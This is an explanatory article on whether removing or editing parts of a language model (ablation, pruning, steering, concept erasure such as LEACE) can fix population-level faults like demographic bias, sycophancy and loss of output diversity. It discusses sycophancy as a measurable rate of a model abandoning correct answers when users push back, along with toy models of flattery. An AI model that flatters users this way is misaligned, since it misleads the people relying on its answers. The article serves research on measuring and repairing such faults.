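# Can removing parts of an AI model fix bias, sycophancy and loss of diversity in its outputs?

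## What are population-level properties, and what does it mean to remove part of a model?

Some faults of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are visible only across many outputs. Suppose someone wants to buy a used bicycle, tells a model the seller's name and asks how much to offer. The model suggests $180, which is a sensible price, as $150 or $220 would be. But over several hundred runs that differ only in the seller's name, the model may suggest lower offers, on average, for sellers with names common among Black Americans than for sellers with names common among white Americans. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test, with 64 names and 100 runs of each prompt. Because the bias is a difference between two averages, nobody could identify a single suggestion as the biased one.

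A population-level property belongs to a model's distribution of outputs over many prompts or samples, so one output alone cannot show it. Researchers have proposed repairing faults of this kind, such as bias, sycophancy and loss of diversity, by acting on one part of the model, for instance by deleting some of its neurons. When can such a repair work? And if the fault does shrink, has the deletion removed its cause, or only changed the results on the prompts that were tested?

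### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to $180 one time and $200 the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often.

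Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the text passes through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. A layer does not replace this vector; it adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

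h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h stands for the vectors on their way through the network. The attention part consists of attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. This is how a seller's name near the start of a prompt can affect the price at the end. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") handles each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector, and the layer then adds that number times a fixed vector that belongs to the neuron.

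A network's weights are the numbers that stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The resulting model can continue a text, but it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, adjust it towards replies that people prefer, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. These steps change the same weights, so they can also shift the probabilities of replies to prompts that nobody examined during post-training.

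A "component" here means any part of a model that someone can single out and change: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a learned feature. Neurons and heads are easy to list because the architecture fixes them. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept appears to vary, with texts about women towards one end, for example, and texts about men towards the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features of this kind as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, which is sensible because the architecture doesn't specify them. A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that have no obvious connection, as Barez and colleagues explain, so deleting it to remove one concept may damage the others. Researchers turned to directions for this reason. Some concepts do seem to have their own direction, though on present evidence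 others do not.

### Rates, gaps and diversity

A rate is the share of outputs that have some trait, taken over a set of prompts and the model's random draws for each prompt. The sycophancy rate, for example, is the share of cases in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees without giving evidence. A single conversation can show that this happens, but a developer who wants to know if a repair worked needs to know whether the model gives way in 3% of such conversations or in 30%. The rate also depends on the prompts, so the same model can have different rates on different sets of prompts.

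A gap is a difference in outcomes between two groups. The bicycle test measures a counterfactual gap, which is the difference that appears when only the group signal in the prompt, such as the name, changes. Demographic parity is another standard, under which groups must receive favourable decisions at equal rates. A model with no counterfactual gap can still fail demographic parity if applicants in the two groups differ in income or experience and the model responds to that difference.

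Prices for pianos and for chairs are on different scales, so Ma and colleagues divide the gap by the spread of the outputs:

standardised mean difference = (mean for Black-associated names − mean for white-associated names) / pooled standard deviation

In an invented example, offers average $180 for sellers in the disadvantaged group and $200 for the others, with a standard deviation of $40 in both groups. The standardised difference is −20/40, or −0.5. If the offers follow a bell curve, the seller from the disadvantaged group gets the higher offer in about 36% of random pairs with one seller from each group. A single pair of outputs is therefore almost no evidence of a difference between the groups, although an average loss of $20 per sale would matter to the sellers.

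Diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. One simple measure is the probability that two answers, drawn at random, are different:

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the probability of one possible answer. Suppose a user wants a name for a character in a story. A model that spreads its answers evenly over ten names scores 0.9. A model that gives one of those names 91% of the time, and each of the other nine 1% of the time, scores 0.17. Every name that either model produces is perfectly good. For longer texts, which almost never match word for word, researchers need a graded measure of difference, but the principle is the same. A fall in diversity after training is diversity collapse. Rates and gaps are at least built from scores that each output can have by itself. Diversity is not, because the smallest thing that carries any information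 about it is a pair of answers to one prompt.

### Ways of removing a component

Ablation means switching off a component's contribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Later layers compute with whatever numbers they receive, so the person running the ablation has to choose numbers to replace the output.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is the obvious choice but a harsh one, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this about its own method. For example, a neuron's activation might always lie between 2.8 and 3.2, slightly higher for one group of names than for the other, and training would fit the later layers to a value near 3. Zeroing the neuron removes the small variation that distinguishes the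 groups, but it also removes the baseline of about 3, which can push later components into states that did not occur in training.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. The neuron in the example would then stay at 3 for every seller, so the name would make no difference through that neuron. The choice of reference set matters a lot, since the average over requests about used goods may be far from the average over all kinds of text. Resample ablation replaces the activation with one from another prompt, such as the same request with a different name.

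The choice of replacement can affect what a study finds. Researchers sometimes keep only the components they believe produce an output and replace the rest. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing the rest with zeros also deletes the components that suppress that output, so the output can be stronger than in the intact model.

Projecting out a direction leaves every neuron and head in place and edits the activations that pass between them. If v is a vector of length 1 along the direction, the edit is

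h′ = h − (v · h) v

The term v · h is the position of h along the direction v. The subtraction sets that position to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A related method, affine editing, moves the position to a chosen value, such as the midpoint between two groups. Editing that aims to make an attribute impossible to read from the representation is usually called concept erasure.

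Pruning permanently sets chosen weights, neurons or heads to zero, and users get the model in that state. Ablation is mostly used for experiments, and it changes the model only during the run in which it is applied. Pruning a whole neuron is mathematically the same as zero ablation and has the same side effects. But pruning can also remove a single weight and leave the neuron's other connections unchanged.

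Steering looks out of place in this company, because it adds something. While the model runs, it changes the activations to

h′ = h + c u

where u is a vector along the direction and c sets the strength, which can be negative. To find u, researchers commonly average the activations over prompts that express a concept, do the same for prompts that express its opposite, and subtract. The connection with removal is clearest in Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, who steer along a direction for gender and let the size of the push depend on the input:

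h′ = h + λ (v · h) v

When λ is −1, this formula is the same as the projection formula. Steering and projecting out both change one coordinate of the activations. Anyone who uses either to correct a fault assumes, like someone who deletes a neuron, that the fault depends on something at a specific place in the network.

Projection and steering can still have quite different effects. Suppose one prompt is at position 3 along the direction and another is at −1. Projection moves both to 0. Steering by a fixed −3 moves them to 0 and −4, so they remain as far apart as before. A uniform shift like this may be enough to change a rate as intended, but it preserves the difference between groups in that layer's activations, so a gap between groups can narrow only through the way later layers respond to the shift.

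### How many outputs it takes

A developer tests a repair by comparing estimates from before and after it, and both contain error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent outputs as √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 5% and 100 outputs, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a measured rate between about 1% and 9% would be unsurprising.

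Now suppose that a model has a sycophancy rate of 5% and that a repair has brought it down to 3%. How many outputs would show this? By convention, the test should report a difference where there is none no more than 5% of the time (the significance level), and it should detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power). On a bell curve these requirements correspond to 1.960 and 0.842 standard errors, so the true difference has to be at least 2.802 standard errors wide. The squared standard error of a difference between two rates is the sum of p(1 − p) for each of them, divided by n. Solving for n gives

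n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.05 − 0.03)²
n = 7.851 × 0.0766 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,503

That is about 1,500 outputs per condition, or 3,000 in all. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives 1,506.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more outputs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 5% from 4% takes about 6,700 outputs per condition. Detecting a change in a gap between groups takes even more, because the developer has to estimate four rates, one for each group before and after the repair, and the errors of all four add up. If the rates are all near 4%, showing that a gap has narrowed by 2 points takes roughly 3,000 outputs for each of the four, or 12,000 in total. Prices require fewer outputs than yes-or-no outcomes, provided the gap is large compared with the spread. *Sample size determination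 across study designs in health professions education research* gives 63 observations per group for a gap of half a standard deviation, and 393 for a gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

These figures assume independent outputs, and a hundred answers to one prompt are not independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

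design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Fifteen prompts with 100 answers each give 1,500 outputs, but if ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and those outputs are worth only about 138 independent ones. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Repetition alone can never cut it by more than two thirds in total, so any further reduction requires new questions. Comparing the intact and altered models takes fewer prompts if both models answer the same ones and are compared prompt by prompt, because whatever makes a prompt easy or hard for both largely cancels out.

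Repeating a prompt is still useful. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) gave the model each combination of prompt and name 100 times in *What's in a Name?*, the audit on which the price test builds. They chose that number to balance statistical power against cost. Studying diversity requires many answers to each of many prompts, because the repeated answers to a prompt are themselves what is being studied. Researchers can't avoid this by lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers, since at temperature zero there is no diversity left to measure. Miller advises against lowering it even for ordinary test scores, because doing so changes the model's behaviour.

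## Can a property of many outputs have a location inside the model?

One objection, if it is sound, means that none of these repairs can work. It holds that a bias is the wrong sort of thing to cut out of a model, because it has no location there. A $20 gap between two groups of sellers, for example, is a difference between two averages, and that difference is no more inside the network than the difference in average height between two school classes is inside one of the classrooms.

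The objection correctly describes what a gap is, but that doesn't settle whether local repairs are possible. Computer scientists have dealt with such properties in ordinary software and have a useful way to describe the problem.

### Properties of sets of runs

A trace is a record of one run of a program. Programmers can check many requirements one trace at a time. For example, a company may forbid a program to send anything over the network after it has read a file, and a single run that does so proves a violation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat a system as the set T of all the traces it can produce, and a requirement of this kind as the set P of acceptable traces. The system meets the requirement if

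T ⊆ P

that is, if every one of its traces is acceptable.

Average response time over all runs doesn't fit this scheme, because whether a delay of three seconds is tolerable depends on the delays in all the other runs. Anyone who is shown one slow run can reply, as Hillel Wayne notes, that it is just an outlier. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement like this a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, each of them the complete behaviour of one acceptable system, and a system satisfies it if

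T ∈ H

Questions about secrecy and robustness often have this form too, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the methods researchers have since developed for checking them. The population-level properties of language models belong to the same family, but they always depend on frequencies. Two models may be capable of exactly the same stories even if one writes a particular plot 90% of the time and the other writes it 50% of the time.

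A property can belong to a whole set of runs and still respond to a change in one place. For example, an online shop's average response time depends on many requests, but one slow database lookup often causes most of the delay. A programmer can lower the average by speeding up that lookup, even though the average isn't located there.

### What a deletion does to a rate, a gap and diversity

The same holds for a language model. The intact model has a distribution of outputs, P, and the model without a given component has another, P′. For any population-level property F, the effect of deleting the component is F(P′) − F(P). This number always exists, though it may be zero. How easily a researcher can trace it to particular outputs depends on whether F is an average of scores (a rate), a difference between two averages (a gap) or a measure that depends on pairs of outputs (diversity).

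The change in a rate is the average of the changes on individual prompts, so a researcher can check which prompts the deletion affected. The change in a gap between two groups is the change in one group's average minus the change in the other's.

Diversity is less well behaved. Suppose an edit moves a small probability e from answer i to answer j. Diversity then changes by

2e(pᵢ − pⱼ) − 2e²

so the result depends on how common the two answers were beforehand. If a model writes plot X 90% of the time and plot Y 10% of the time, moving five percentage points from X to Y raises diversity from 0.18 to 0.255. If the two plots start with their frequencies the other way round, the identical move lowers it from 0.18 to 0.095. A component that nudges stories towards Y therefore has no fixed contribution to diversity at all.

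Removing part of a model can also change a property of its outputs even if the property wasn't located in that part. If someone deletes so many layers that the model produces only gibberish, its sycophancy rate falls to zero and its price gap vanishes, but this doesn't show that the sycophancy was in the deleted layers.

### Three toy models

In the first toy model, every seller starts from an offer of $100. Part A adds $4 for sellers in group 1, and part B adds $3 for sellers in group 2.

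| Parts deleted | Offer to group 1 | Offer to group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $104 | $103 | $1 |
| B | $104 | $100 | $4 |
| A | $100 | $103 | −$3 |
| A and B | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Each part has a clear effect on the gap, and deleting either one alone makes the gap larger, so it makes little sense to ask which of them contains the $1 gap. But both parts need information about the seller's group. If both read it from the same direction in the activations, setting that direction to one value for every seller closes the gap with a single edit. The gap itself still has no location, but the information that produces it passes through that direction, which is earlier in the network than A and B. A developer who searched for "the biased part" only among A and B would miss it.

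The second toy model flatters the user whenever either of two parts fires, and both parts fire on the same 20% of prompts. Its flattery rate stays at 20% when one part is deleted and falls to zero when both are, so a researcher who tests one part at a time will see no effect from either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this with a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

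The effect of deleting one part depends on how much the two overlap. If they fired independently, each on 20% of prompts, the rate would be 36%, and deleting either would bring it down to 20%. Mueller thinks overlap in neural networks is usually partial like this, with contributions that mostly add up, so a test can detect some effect from each part. When he wrote, nobody had shown exact duplicates firing together in a large language model, but researchers had found backups, which have little effect until another part fails.

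In the third toy model, the stories have plot X 90% of the time and plot Y the other 10%. Two random stories share a plot with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A developer who wants more variety finds the part that produces plot X and deletes it. Every story now has plot Y, so the probability of a match rises to 100%.

Deleting the source of a repeated answer can still increase diversity. The model in the earlier example gives one name 91% of the time and nine others 1% each. If deleting the source of the most common name left the other nine equally likely, diversity would rise from 0.17 to 0.89. Whether the deletion succeeds depends on how the model behaves without the deleted part, which can't be learned by studying the part itself.

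The same problem occurs in software engineering. If a changed program can do fewer things than the original and nothing new, Clarkson and Schneider call it a refinement. Refinement never breaks a requirement that applies to each trace separately, so if every story was grammatical before the change, every story still is. But refinement can break a hyperproperty. They describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but removing the first two options leaves a program that always prints the secret.

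### Can damage reveal what a part does?

Neuroscientists have long worried about using deletion as evidence, since studying injuries is one of the oldest ways to link parts of the brain to abilities. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a recorded interview from 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory recalls making this point in his first paper. If a radio howls after someone removes a part, that doesn't show the part was there to suppress howling, because what remains is a different system in which every other part works under new conditions. Someone could make the same mistake about part B in the first toy model. Removing B raises the gap from $1 to $4, so B might look like a safeguard against bias, but it only favours the other group.

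Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried deletion on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

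It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Whether a game starts is a very coarse outcome, since almost everything on the chip contributes to it. Jonas and Kording suspect they would have learned more from removals if they had made the processor repeat a single operation. A counterfactual gap is a much narrower outcome, because only the name changes between the two prompts.

There is also evidence that better-designed deletions can find causes that simple ones miss. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. Cutting one connection, a loop from a neuron back to itself, did more harm than cutting any other. Yet deleting that neuron with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did almost nothing. The neuron represented the action "do nothing", and the loop suppressed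 its activity. Without the loop, a signal from another neuron activated it so strongly that the player froze. Cutting that incoming signal as well restored the network's play. Neurologists call this pattern, in which a second injury undoes the effects of the first, the Sprague effect.

Single deletions could not have revealed this, so Fakhar and Hilgetag deleted parts in many combinations and computed each part's Shapley value, which is the average difference the part makes over the possible sets of other parts. For the first toy model, the values are $4 for A and −$3 for B, which add up to the gap of $1. This account of the causes is correct and complete, and it shows that the small gap results from two larger effects in opposite directions. The number of combinations doubles with every part added, so researchers working on large networks have to test a sample of them.

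In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual methods can distinguish different causes. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. Under one rule the model had to copy an item from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and an automated search then found the difference too. Together, these results answer Gregory's worry fairly well as far as causes go. A researcher with full access to a network, enough computing time and a narrow question can find out what a part does.

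Finding the one place where something happens is harder. Makou and colleagues also extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task. A circuit is a set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour largely without the rest of the model. Circuits extracted with common words differed in structure from those extracted with rare words, and repeated searches on the same kind of input also found different circuits. Yet the circuits did the same computation and could largely replace one another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports similar ambiguity in very small networks, about both the steps of a computation and where it happens.

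Whether a habit appears to be localised also depends partly on how many components the researcher lets the search keep. Code-writing models tend to use Python when nobody names a language, which is a property of many outputs. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) looked for a small group of components behind this preference in 15 combinations of model and alternative language. When the search could keep 12 components, it found a group that outperformed random groups in the expected direction in one of the 15 cases. When it could keep 40, it found such a group in six of the 15.

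### When removal should work

A repair needs less than a unique location. Suppose that a seller's name affects the offer only through one internal variable z, and that x stands for everything else in the prompt. The average offer is then some function f(x, z). If z takes the value z₁ for one group and z₂ for the other,

gap = average over x of [f(x, z₁) − f(x, z₂)]

Now fix z at the same constant c for every seller. The bracket becomes f(x, c) − f(x, c), which is zero for every prompt. Nobody has to find the gap itself in the network, only the variable that carries the difference. From this case and the three toy models, it is possible to list what a removal needs:

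1. The property runs through one variable that researchers can identify.
2. The desired value of the property is the one the model reaches when that variable is absent or uninformative.
3. No backup takes over.
4. Nothing that users want depends on the variable.
5. The inputs in use resemble the inputs tested.

A removal should work if it meets all five conditions. It may also work without meeting them all, as deleting A and B together does, but then the developer needs to know how the parts combine.

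The variable can be a direction spread over thousands of neurons rather than one physical part, provided that all the relevant information passes through it. Mueller calls such a place a causal bottleneck and sees no general reason to expect single neurons or attention heads to be bottlenecks. The complete vector that one layer passes to the next is a bottleneck, but it carries all the other information too. Removing the property without removing that other information requires a bottleneck between these two scales, and whether one exists depends on the model.

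The words "absent or uninformative" cover two different operations. Zeroing and giving every seller the same ordinary value both close the gap, but zeroing can also remove a baseline that later layers need, as with the neuron near 3 in the earlier example. The two operations can have very different effects. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, so by the usual standards the selected neurons matter to the answer. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they held no detectable information about any particular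 city. Replacing the value is usually the more relevant test for a developer who wants a model to stop using some piece of information.

For some properties, neither operation produces the desired result. Removal suits a rate or a gap that should be zero, though whether a gap should be zero is a judgement about fairness that no experiment can make. Diversity is different because the goal is a spread of answers, and the model has to be able to produce that spread once the variable is gone. The model with plots X and Y can't. The original objection is strongest for diversity, since there may be nothing in a model whose removal would make its answers varied.

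Backups spoil a repair, and this is easy to miss because the experiment that finds a part may also activate its backup. Yavuz made small models give a wrong answer to two-step questions by overwriting 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups of neurons with no member in common were each enough to cause the wrong answer. This is only a hint of how much duplication there can be, because parts that can push an answer in one direction are not quite the same as parts that replace each other after a deletion. Still, it is a reason to repeat both the search and the measurement after every removal.

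It is hard to foresee whether a model also uses the variable for something useful. For example, the name that lowers an offer also lets the model address a reply to the right person. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict the effects of steering. For 3,000 questions, the researchers measured how clearly a model's activations separated the right answer from a wrong one, then steered the model and checked the effects on that question, on related knowledge and on unrelated abilities. Measures of where the information sat predicted these effects poorly, and a small trial of the steering predicted them much better. Given one case where stronger steering had a particular effect and one where it did not, forecasts based mainly on the trial rated the first as more likely to show the effect about 80 to 83% of the time in three models, compared with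 50% for guessing. The study measured changes in the probabilities of set answers, not free text, so the figures may not carry over to conversations. They do suggest that a developer learns more about what steering will do from a cautious trial than from locating the information more precisely.

Whether a test set matches actual use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the same deletion can lower the overall rate of sycophancy on one mix of conversations and raise it on another. Suppose a model gives in to users in 10% of both short and long conversations, and a deletion lowers this to 2% in short conversations but raises it to 14% in long ones. The overall rate falls to 3.2% on a test set where 90% of conversations are short, but rises to 10.4% in actual use if only 30% are short.

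Differences between prompt sets can be far larger than this. Kumar and colleagues scored how strongly code models commit to one programming language, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The score was about 1.6 on prompts built to force a choice of language at the next word. It was about 0.01 on ordinary code, because the next word in a program usually doesn't reveal the language. The effects of an intervention can also depend on the prompt. The neuron groups that changed an answer in Yavuz's experiments usually had a similar effect when he rephrased the question, but a much weaker one on questions about other subjects.

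## Does hiding group membership from a model make its decisions fair?

The obvious variable to remove to reduce demographic bias is group membership. Without information about applicants' groups, a model cannot treat otherwise equal applicants differently because of them. This reasoning holds in a test that changes only the name, as the formula for the counterfactual gap showed. But real applicants from two groups may also differ in income, address and work history, and whether the decisions are fair then depends on which standard of fairness they have to meet.

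### Three standards and two gaps

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a bank loan, and a model decides as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Approved, among those who would not | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 56 (56%) | 38 (38%) |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 63% |

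Let A be the applicant's group, D = 1 an approval, and Y = 1 a loan that the applicant would repay. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

The bank's model fails this standard, with rates of 56% and 38%. It does satisfy equalised odds, a standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative. Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome:

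P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Calibration is a standard for scores. If a model gives some applicants a probability s of repaying, then a share s of them should repay, in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2) = s

For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. The bank's model fails this test too, since 86% of approved applicants repay in one group and 63% in the other.

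Parity by itself is a weak guarantee. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could achieve it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever the groups repay at different rates. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, a bank that approved exactly those people would violate parity.

The 18-point difference in approvals is an observed gap between real groups, which is a different quantity from the counterfactual gap. Write the chance of approval as f(x, z), where z is the group signal and x is the rest of the application. Then

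observed gap = average of f(x, z₁) over group 1's applications − average of f(x, z₂) over group 2's
counterfactual gap = average of f(x, z₁) − f(x, z₂) over one set of applications

A model can have an observed gap without a counterfactual one, for instance if the groups differ in income. It can also have a large counterfactual gap and no observed one, such as when it gives group 2 a bonus that offsets that group's lower incomes. Hiding z closes the counterfactual gap but leaves whatever part of the observed gap comes from x. In the bonus example, hiding z would open an observed gap.

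### When other inputs reveal the group

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a standard called fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as race or sex. The main objection, they note, is that other inputs can contain the same information. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had already made this point about online profiles in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They argue that deleting the fields for a user's sex and romantic interests almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had found that his male friends' stated preferences could reveal it. They call such duplicates redundant encodings. An older example is redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color.

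Suppose 80% of group 2 and 20% of group 1 live in the south of a city, and a bank's model has learned to lower the approval chances of anyone who lives there by 10 percentage points. Group 2 loses 8 points on average and group 1 loses 2, so the model adds 6 points to the gap between the groups without receiving group membership as an input. A test that swaps only applicants' names would miss this, because the address stays the same.

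Erasure inside the network looks more promising than deleting an input, because it aims at the information itself, whichever words supplied it. If it succeeds completely, there is a strong guarantee. Let R be the model's internal representation of an application after the edit, and suppose that R is statistically independent of the group, so that each value of R is equally common in both. If the model computes its decision from R alone, then

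P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(D = 1 | R = r) P(R = r | A = a) = Σ P(D = 1 | R = r) P(R = r)

where the sums run over all values r. The last expression does not contain a, so the approval rate is the same in both groups. This holds however complicated the later layers are, and whatever they do with R.

In a transformer, editing one token's vector does not meet the condition "from R alone", because a later attention head can copy information about the group from another token. The edit has to make the vectors of all the tokens, taken together, independent of the group. The guarantee covers only the erased attribute, not smaller groups within the groups it defines. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser whose system satisfies parity for people with HIV but can still single out those among them who have AIDS.

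### What erasure methods achieve

The first well-known attempts at erasure involved word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and set that position to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Two years later another group trained embeddings that concentrated gender in a single coordinate, which users could drop.

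Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that both methods left most of the pattern in place. They used an algorithm with no gender information to sort the vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% in the ordinary embeddings. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second. Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" even when it is no closer to "she" than to "he".

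One response was to remove more directions. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. Repetition is needed because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute, but each round also removes other information. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues used this method to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

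Their own method, LEACE, removed 17 dimensions for the same task. It rests on a theorem: no linear reader can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its average score for a group is simply its score for the group's average. If the averages are equal, so are the average scores. For two groups, and for activations that vary equally in all directions, the edit is

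h′ = h − (v · (h − μ)) v

where μ is the overall average and v is a vector of length 1 that points from one group's average to the other's. This is the affine editing described earlier, with every position along v moved to the overall average. For other data, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they do vary equally, then makes the edit and reverses the rescaling. Of all edits of this linear kind that equalise the averages, it changes the activations least. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of deleting a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, for activations that are already rescaled and centred on zero.

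A model's representations can have the same average for two groups and still depend on group membership. Suppose that half of group 1 is at −1 along some direction and half is at +1, while everyone in group 2 is at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE, which equalizes group averages, changes nothing. But a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 will approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 2. The cutoff makes the decision nonlinear, even if the score behind it is linear. A later layer could also identify every applicant's group with just two neurons, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values.

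*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) showed that classifiers with more than two options can leak the attribute in a similar way. In this example, a classifier that sorts applicants into low, middle and high would put everyone in group 2, and no one else, in the middle.

Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on a fairness problem. They used BERT to represent short biographies, erased gender, and predicted each person's profession. For each profession, they measured the difference between the shares of men and women whom the classifier identified correctly. Erasure lowered the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose back to 0.158, so most of the improvement had depended on the classifier not adapting to the erasure. A developer who erases a direction and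 then continues to train the model should expect to lose some of the improvement too.

Nonlinear readers can still recover much of the information about an attribute after LEACE has erased it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They scored each reader by how often it ranked a random person with the erased attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new photographs, linear readers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

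These networks were built to find the attribute, but the later layers of a language model learned to work with unedited activations and may not use the attribute in this form, so the scores measure what a model could use, which may be more than it does use. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers projected out a direction that distinguished memorised text in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The difference along that direction fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer but had partly recovered two layers later, and the model still recited the text. The experiment was not about demographic groups, but it is a reason to check every later layer after an erasure. Because of this rebuilding, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to each layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits.

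Full independence requires nonlinear erasure, which *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described as largely an open problem. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that it is infeasible to hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Newer methods have made progress under restricted conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but the method needs the full distribution of the representations over a finite set of values, which is hard to estimate from little data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an ideal case in which the erased representation is independent of the attribute and adding the attribute back makes it possible to reconstruct the original exactly, so the erasure has lost nothing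 else.

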